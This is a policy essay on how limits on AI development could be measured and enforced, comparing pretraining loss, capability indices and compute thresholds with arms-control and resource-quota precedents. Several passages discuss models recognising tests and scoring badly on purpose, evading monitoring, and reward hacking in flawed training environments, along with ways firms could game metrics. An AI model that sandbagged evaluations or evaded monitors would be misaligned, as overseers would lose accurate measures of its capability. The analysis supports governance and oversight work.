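Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have studied why governments manage to verify limits on some weapons and not others. They focus on two properties of the technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, checking a limit requires closer monitoring. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn a great deal about others, or about valuable commercial processes.

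| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s, checked by satellite | Warships, checked by espionage |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material, checked by inspectors in civilian plants | Modern biotechnology and cyber weapons, with no effective verification |

Biological weapons present both problems. Daley writes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

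The talks on adding verification to the convention also failed for political reasons, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Governments worry about confidentiality because inspectors would enter ordinary laboratories and factories, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument about integration. The dispute over export controls had much less to do with whether anyone could check compliance with the ban.

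The success of SALT I also has competing explanations. The superpowers discussed a similar missile freeze in 1964, but the Soviet Union rejected the inspections the United States wanted. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like the rockets used for space launches. Other scholars stress that the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear forces. All three conditions changed between 1964 and 1972, so comparing the two negotiations can't show which change mattered most.

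Governments may also accept or reject a limit for reasons unrelated to checking it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that they seek advantage over their rivals as well as disarmament and stability, and that President Nixon's negotiators pursued several of these aims at once. Vaynman's own book argues that domestic politics matters. When a rival has a new leader or a political crisis, its opponents become less certain that it will cheat, and may risk an agreement if it comes with strict monitoring. These theories help to explain when governments want a limit, while distinguishability and integration are more useful for explaining how difficult it is to check one.

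Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst group, and suggest restricting what countries do with it instead of what they possess. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about the large clusters of chips used for training, because they are visible and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may also be used for commercial or secret military work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks cryptographic methods could make inspection less revealing by letting an inspector confirm a fact about a computation without seeing the data behind it. Harack considers current versions good enough for commercial models but doubts that they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

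### Who can insist on a count

A limit sometimes leads people to develop the measurements needed to enforce it. East Texas introduced tenders and certificates after years of hot oil, and British Columbia's fishermen helped design their camera system after the government threatened to close the fishery. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with medium-range missiles, which were too mobile for satellites to track. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. By the time the two sides signed a treaty in 1987, the Americans had devised a sensor for a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

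But a limit also gives anyone who is breaking it a reason to prevent a count, as the Soviet Union did for 17 years. Whether a count happens depends mainly on whether somebody can make the holders accept one. Congress could order power companies to install meters, and Canada could close a fishery. But any member of the Whaling Commission could ignore a decision by objecting within 90 days, and the Commission couldn't punish a country that broke the rules it had accepted. Rival governments have nobody above them either, so they get a count only when each side wants the agreement enough to open its own factories or bases to inspectors.

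A government can therefore adopt a limit without a count, though a missing count can make agreement harder. The claim that it can't enforce a limit without one still holds. A limit can also give people a reason to build the count, but that works mainly where somebody can insist on it or every party wants the agreement enough to accept being checked. The evidence used for enforcement can be rough, as it was for battleships, or measure a substitute, as it did for missiles, but it has to come from someone who doesn't gain from getting it wrong. Adopting a limit before that evidence exists causes problems. In Texas most producers were cutting back while others sold hot oil, and by 1933 a legislative committee was calling the Railroad Commission "incompetent". According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, a bill to strip the Railroad Commission of oil regulation failed only after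 drunken supporters of the bill had put a state senator in hospital. The sulphur dioxide law avoided these problems by setting both a cap and a deadline for installing meters, with the meters due before the cap took effect.

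## Capability as the quantity to limit

Capability is AI development's closest equivalent to a fishery's catch. Researchers can't measure it directly, but they have several measures that correlate with it. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether one of these, pretraining loss, could serve as the basis for a limit.

### What pretraining loss measures

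A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To find the loss, a tester runs the model over text it hasn't seen, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms. For n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", then "like" 40% and "chocolate" 5%, the negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.30. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, or 10 in this example. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

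Loss has advantages for a regulator. Nobody has to write or mark an exam, and a company can track its loss during training, so it could stop before crossing a limit. Loss also reflects improvements in method, because a company that learns to train a better predictor with the same chips will see its loss fall while its compute stays the same. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who thought loss was a much better guide than compute for that reason, but wasn't sure it was the right one.

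### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures for the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of about 0.904, which is a perplexity of 2.5. This is far below the figure for the chocolate sentence because much of a computer program is easy to predict.

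Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence regardless of how much of the research AI does. Based on the recent trend, he expects transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects that by then today's methods of auditing models will work less well and models will be more aware of when someone is testing or training them.

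*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the resulting proposal. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

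Larsen and colleagues list the four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies. A loss figure is detached from the kind of test result that developers can act on. Progress outside pretraining doesn't affect the loss, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Losses are hard to compare across companies, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that didn't adjust for this would bind Anthropic sooner.

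Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this error, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that the adjustment was easy. But *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) shows that the result also depends on the length of the text and how a tester feeds it to the model. A rule would have to specify all of these, much as American oil buyers settled on measuring volume at 60°F. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts. It would have to keep them secret, because a company near the limit could train its model to do badly on them.

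Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can know which word or variable name a writer will choose. This floor is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much a given fall in loss matters. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes an eighth.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers either. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every question, so its top answer is always right, and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 10% on the last, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.24.

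### The faster fall since February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, a company would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks. A small error in placing the limit would therefore matter much less than before, but developers would have little time to prepare before reaching it.

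Part of the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new method produced fewer tokens from the same code, it would have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the earlier progress, making the change in 2026 look sharper than it was. The new method can't have caused the recent fall itself, because OpenAI adopted it almost two years before the bend.

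Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code while putting more emphasis on code in training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, provides some evidence against this worry. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found that the three losses were closely correlated. They could still diverge for OpenAI's models, which he couldn't test.

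The fall may also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. thezvi instead takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is speeding up. Both accounts fit the published data, but the gains from catching up would eventually run out, so the losses of the next few models should help show which is right.

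### Capability indices and time horizons

Loss describes a model partway through its training. To measure what a finished model can do, researchers give it benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

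score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, and one at 160 scores 88%. Researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores. They can then compare models that took different tests, as long as there is enough overlap.

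The resulting scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, which Epoch sets by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering were released.

The scores have wide margins of error. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the estimate is 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range covers more than five months of progress at the recent rate. The four highest-scoring models released by the end of July 2026 all had estimates above 161, but their intervals all extended below 160. If a law had set the limit at 160, a regulator who had to be 95% sure of a breach could not have acted against any of them.

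A task time horizon measures an AI model's capability in human working time. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. If the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is four hours. If a law defined the horizon at 80% success instead, the same model's horizon would be one hour.

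Hours are easier to understand than index points, but testing longer horizons takes much more work. To measure a horizon of about a month, METR would need tasks that take people a month. Timing just one person on each of 50 such tasks would require more than four years of paid work.

### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures for pacing and called loss an excellent research tool, but he argued against basing a limit on loss alone because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, companies could manipulate it, and the limit could push them towards riskier training.

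oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the exchange, gives the figures for reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The comparison is even clearer for OpenAI's models, and Epoch's scores support it:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
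|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | About 129 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index and nine points higher on Epoch's. thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Epoch's capability score rose from 126 to 153 between those two models.

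Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. For models with the same loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit on loss would therefore cut the rate of progress by about half at most, with a margin of error from a quarter to almost two-thirds. The real effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more work into other ways of improving their models, but halving the rate of progress would still be a large effect for one rule.

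Kaplan believes companies could worsen a model's loss at almost no cost without making the model weaker, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Suppose a company trains its model always to put 5% of its probability on a meaningless marker that never appears in real text. Every correct token's probability falls by a twentieth, so the loss rises by 0.05, say from 0.69 to 0.74. The company then blocks the marker whenever anyone uses the model, and the model works as well as before. The rise in loss would offset more than two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

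An auditor who looked at the probabilities would soon notice that marker. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that a company could defend as ordinary research, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily sabotage its loss on a known set of texts, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

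The objection about riskier training is that companies that obeyed the limit honestly would do more reinforcement learning, because they could not improve pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to satisfy the scoring system without doing the task properly. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow progress and still make each new model more dangerous. The added danger would depend on whether companies used the extra time to fix their environments.

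Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these could be combined with Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Measuring capability and evasion requires testing a finished model, which is too late to stop a company from building it.

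### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues work for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They would support even a simple limit on loss, provided a reasonable outside body judged compliance. They think other approaches would work better, but that this one would gain time and give companies a standard to improve later.

They worry that unused progress would accumulate while the limit was in force. Companies could stop training better predictors but keep discovering how to train them. If they did so for a year at the rate seen since February 2026, and the limit then ended, the next training run could lower the loss by 0.156 at once, as much as seven years of progress at the old rate. A Texas operator built up pressure in much the same way by shutting in a well before its test. Theft or a leak could also give the new methods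 to a rival that had never accepted the limit.

Larsen and colleagues argue that unused progress makes the limit harmful only if faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good, and that companies might keep the limit or relax it slowly. They would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into AI researchers better than any human. Those systems could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

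### Ceilings and speed limits

A ceiling on capability needs a scale that ranks models correctly. A speed limit on capability growth, which Amodei has proposed, also needs the steps on that scale to be equal in size. Barrels of oil meet this requirement, because going from 100 to 200 adds as much oil as going from 200 to 300, but no measure of AI capability does.

The gaps between models on a capability index depend on the curve that the researchers chose. Five models that score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on a benchmark are evenly spaced on Epoch's curve. On a curve based on the normal distribution, which might fit the data about as well, the last gap would be about 30% smaller than the first. The choice of curve has little effect on Epoch's overall trend, because averaging over many benchmarks leaves the models in nearly the same order with similar gaps.

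The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Developers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so new ones tend to be harder as models improve. If the new benchmarks also covered a narrower range of ability, progress could look steady while it was slowing. The formula can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which is doubtful.

Percentage limits are worse because they depend on the scale. Ten per cent of a score of 160 on Epoch's index is 16 points, more than the best models gain in a year, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the index and scores 150 on the present one. Ten per cent of a four-hour time horizon is 24 minutes. If the time horizon doubles each time the index rises by a fixed number of points, progress that is linear on the index is exponential in the time horizon.

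Governments could agree to treat all steps on one capability index as equal, much as the START treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. But a missile's type stayed the same between inspections, while a capability index changes whenever its maintainers add a benchmark.

The maintainers of a capability index have to keep adding benchmarks because models keep reaching the top of the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the benchmark with slope a = 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 index points, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to seven, or half a year of progress. If the benchmark has 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so one lucky guess or one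 error in the answer key could decide whether a model broke the limit.

### Reasons to score badly

Companies advertise high benchmark scores, so at present they have an incentive to get the best performance they can from their models. A company near a legal limit on capability would want a lower score, just as the Texas operator who reported good wells as marginal wanted to understate what they could produce.

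A model that recognises a test may perform differently in it than in real work, a version of the observer effect seen on New England's boats. It might do badly on the test because the company trained it to, or because it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, so this problem would grow as they approached his limit.

Deliberate failure by the model is much less of a risk when measuring loss, because the tester sets no task and only reads off the probabilities the model gives to ordinary text. Loss is therefore worth keeping as a cross-check. If a company's base models predict text better every few months while the finished versions barely improve on benchmarks, an auditor should ask why.

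### Capability and the five tests

Loss can have a defined unit if an outside body fixes the texts and procedure used to measure it. Index scores are less exact, but Anthropic's and Epoch's figures for the seven models in Kaplan's comparison differ by at most about two points. This agreement is encouraging, although the two indices probably share many benchmarks and neither company was trying to score badly.

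Outsiders can measure some models without help. Ivanov tested open-weight models on his own machine, leaving out one that was too big for it, and anyone with access to a released model can run benchmarks on it. Outsiders can't use either method on a model that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI's loss chart includes an unreleased internal model, and outsiders know its loss only because OpenAI published it. To measure such models, an inspector would need a right of entry and a way of finding out which models exist.

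Most models have one known developer, so attribution is usually simple. Attribution is harder when a company improves an open-weight model that another developer trained, because most of the capability then comes from the original developer's work. Capability scores also can't be added together like tonnes of fish. Two models that score 150 are not equivalent to one that scores 300, so there is no total for a regulator to divide into shares and no surplus for one company to sell to another. A capability quota would therefore have to cap the capability of each company's models or limit how fast it rises.

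A company could hide capability even without a fake marker or a model that fails on purpose, because capability depends partly on how people run the system. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each answer, scores 161.7. A company could submit the lower-scoring version for testing and use the higher-scoring one for its own research. The test would have to specify how much computing power the model may use, and the limit would then have to cover use as well as development.

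The index tracks the harm more closely than loss does because it measures finished models, but it has the same weakness as the blue whale unit. Two models can have the same overall score while one is much better at breaking into computers. A regulator mainly worried about cyberattacks could instead cap scores on tests of that skill. Models can reach the maximum score on those tests too. GPT-6 Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, so that benchmark can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

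## Computing power as the quantity to limit

Proposals to limit AI development usually limit compute because it depends on things an inspector can find. Chips, unlike training methods, can't be copied in minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for limiting compute: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and compute can be measured.

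The chips also come from very few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. A regulator with access to those five firms could count nearly every new AI chip before anyone switched it on. The Railroad Commission, by contrast, had to watch thousands of operators in East Texas.

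### Adding up a training run

The compute in a training run is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose a company runs 20,000 of them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

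20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An auditor can check this against the model itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. If the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and trains on 25 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹³ = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

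The two figures agree to within 3%. Texas officials similarly compared a lease's run tickets with the level in its tanks. If the chip records had come to 9 × 10²⁵, the company would have had to explain how it had used the chips for the other third of the time.

An inspector can check the number of chips and days fairly easily, but utilisation is harder to check. The company would reduce the recorded run to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by reporting 30% utilisation instead of 40%. A regulator could avoid disputes over utilisation by assuming 40% for everyone, but a company whose engineers reached 50% would then use a quarter more compute than its record showed.

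### Disputes over what to count

Analysts add up different chips by counting them as equivalents of a standard chip, usually the H100. The older A100 has about 32% of an H100's peak speed, so 10,000 A100s count as roughly 3,200 H100s.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed works badly when their balance of arithmetic and memory speed differs from the H100's. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but moves data in and out of memory faster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model, so counting an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 greatly understates its value for that work. A company with a quota in H100-equivalents would want chips like this, just as whalers with a quota in blue whale units preferred blue whales.

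Precision causes another problem, because a chip can do more operations each second with shorter, less exact numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, the format in the example above. An inspector who knew only the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation could therefore put the same run at either 6.2 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. American export rules deal with this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, which gives the H100 about the same score either way. But according to Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of AI models, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their score would more than double with the shorter numbers.

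Regulators also have to decide which computation to count toward a model's total. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not the experiments that came before. Distillation, in which a company trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is harder to account for. If the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 5 × 10²⁵, a rule that counts only the small model's training leaves out most of the computation used to produce it.

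### Thresholds that trigger duties

Several laws already use compute thresholds, but crossing one brings extra duties, not a ban.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about models, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about models, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

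In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that New York will keep the incident reports secret. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November 2026.

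Later that month, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said it would burden smaller developers because it was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

All these rules rely on companies to report their own compute. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures. California's bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped this requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

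Self-reporting may be good enough when crossing a threshold only means paperwork, since a company near it loses little by registering. A quota would give the company much more reason to cheat. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a quota carried the same fines, breaking it would add at most about 2% to the cost of the run.

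### Hard limits on compute

Treaty proposals go further and forbid training runs above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and list thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest, banning training above 10²⁴. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed a cap at 10²⁷.

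The 20,000-chip cluster in the example would reach the lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, but would need four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁷. The lower limit is a tenth of the size of run that triggers duties in Europe, and the upper limit is ten times the size that triggers them in California.

California is also considering a domestic quota. The 18 November announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes a recommendation for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would set proportional limits on the compute that companies use for AI research and let the government change those limits over time. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill and expects that it could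 seriously slow AI progress.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

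Those models fall below the compute thresholds in California and New York. The laws can still apply to Anthropic if any of its models exceeds the threshold, and Vladimir_Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable probably do. But a quota of 10²⁶ operations for each model would have allowed most of the year's Claude releases. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, which would have put most of the year's Claude models below that threshold too.

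The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can measure a training run. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Opus 4 models. After reading Kaplan's article, he instead estimated a model that uses 450 billion parameters for each token and trains on 60 tokens per parameter. This implies about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of his earlier figure, and is still a guess. An inspector with no better evidence would have to allow a margin of error so wide that a company could exceed its quota several times over. Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's own statement.

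### Effort creep in computing

The main objection to a compute quota is that compute is an input. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capability to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that produce the same capability with less compute. This is AI's version of effort creep, and it is extremely fast. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that such improvements made training about six times as efficient each year. The time for one unit of compute to double in effect is then:

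ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.39 years

The computing power needed to reach a given capability halves in less than five months, whereas fishing power that grows by 2.6% a year takes 27 years to double. To hold capability at the level that a 10²⁶ cap allows today, a regulator would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ within a year.

The table shows how quickly such a model could come within reach of a small company, if efficiency kept growing at that rate:

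| Years from now | Compute needed to match a 10²⁶ model of today | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 weeks |

The lower rows are less certain. Some methods may help large runs more than small ones, in which case a small cluster wouldn't get the full benefit. The rate may also change, especially if a limit leaves researchers with less compute for experiments.

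A fixed threshold also becomes outdated because training runs use more and more compute. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest runs doubled about every six months, increasing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. As companies build bigger models, more models cross the threshold, while better methods allow others to reach dangerous capabilities below it.

backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such plan, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them. If much smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan's creators thought, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

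Vladimir_Nesov is less sure, because the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He supposes that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0 and that newer methods would cut this by two-thirds, so a covert project would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Even if these speculative figures are right, the protection might not last long. With methods improving sixfold each year, the requirement would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

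### Lowering the limit, or limiting the total

Regulators can lower a cap as methods improve, just as some fisheries reduce fishing days. To offset sixfold annual progress, they would have to cut the cap by about 14% every month, and any error in their estimate of progress would compound. If they plan for fourfold progress and cut the cap to a quarter of its level each year, but the true rate is sixfold, the capability it allows will still rise as if compute had grown by half each year. After three years, the cap will allow as much capability as if they had set it 3.4 times higher than they intended.

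A cap also becomes harder to enforce as it is lowered. More companies can exceed it, smaller buildings can hold enough chips to do so, and eventually it covers ordinary research that nobody meant to restrict.

A limit on each company's total compute may work better than a limit on each run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. At the rough cost per run used above, this would pay for about 285 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but a cap on single runs would still not limit most of the company's computing.

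Total compute also affects how fast methods improve, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan, who stresses algorithmic progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on total compute would therefore slow the search for better training methods, whereas a limit on days at sea doesn't stop an engineer on shore from designing a better sonar.

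Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI systems quadruple a company's research labour and its research compute also quadruples, the rate of progress quadruples. If compute stays fixed, the rate only roughly doubles. The model also suggests that a limit on compute would have to be severe to slow research on its own. With labour unchanged, halving the rate of progress would require cutting research compute by almost 80%.

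METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would have expanded its research compute to match its more productive researchers, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He thinks this strengthens the case for limiting research compute. He assumes the exact exponents but says his main result doesn't depend on them.

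### Finding and tracking the chips

A limit on total compute requires a register of who has which chips, and where. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the most complete public attempt at one, by Epoch AI. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

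Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is easy to see. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

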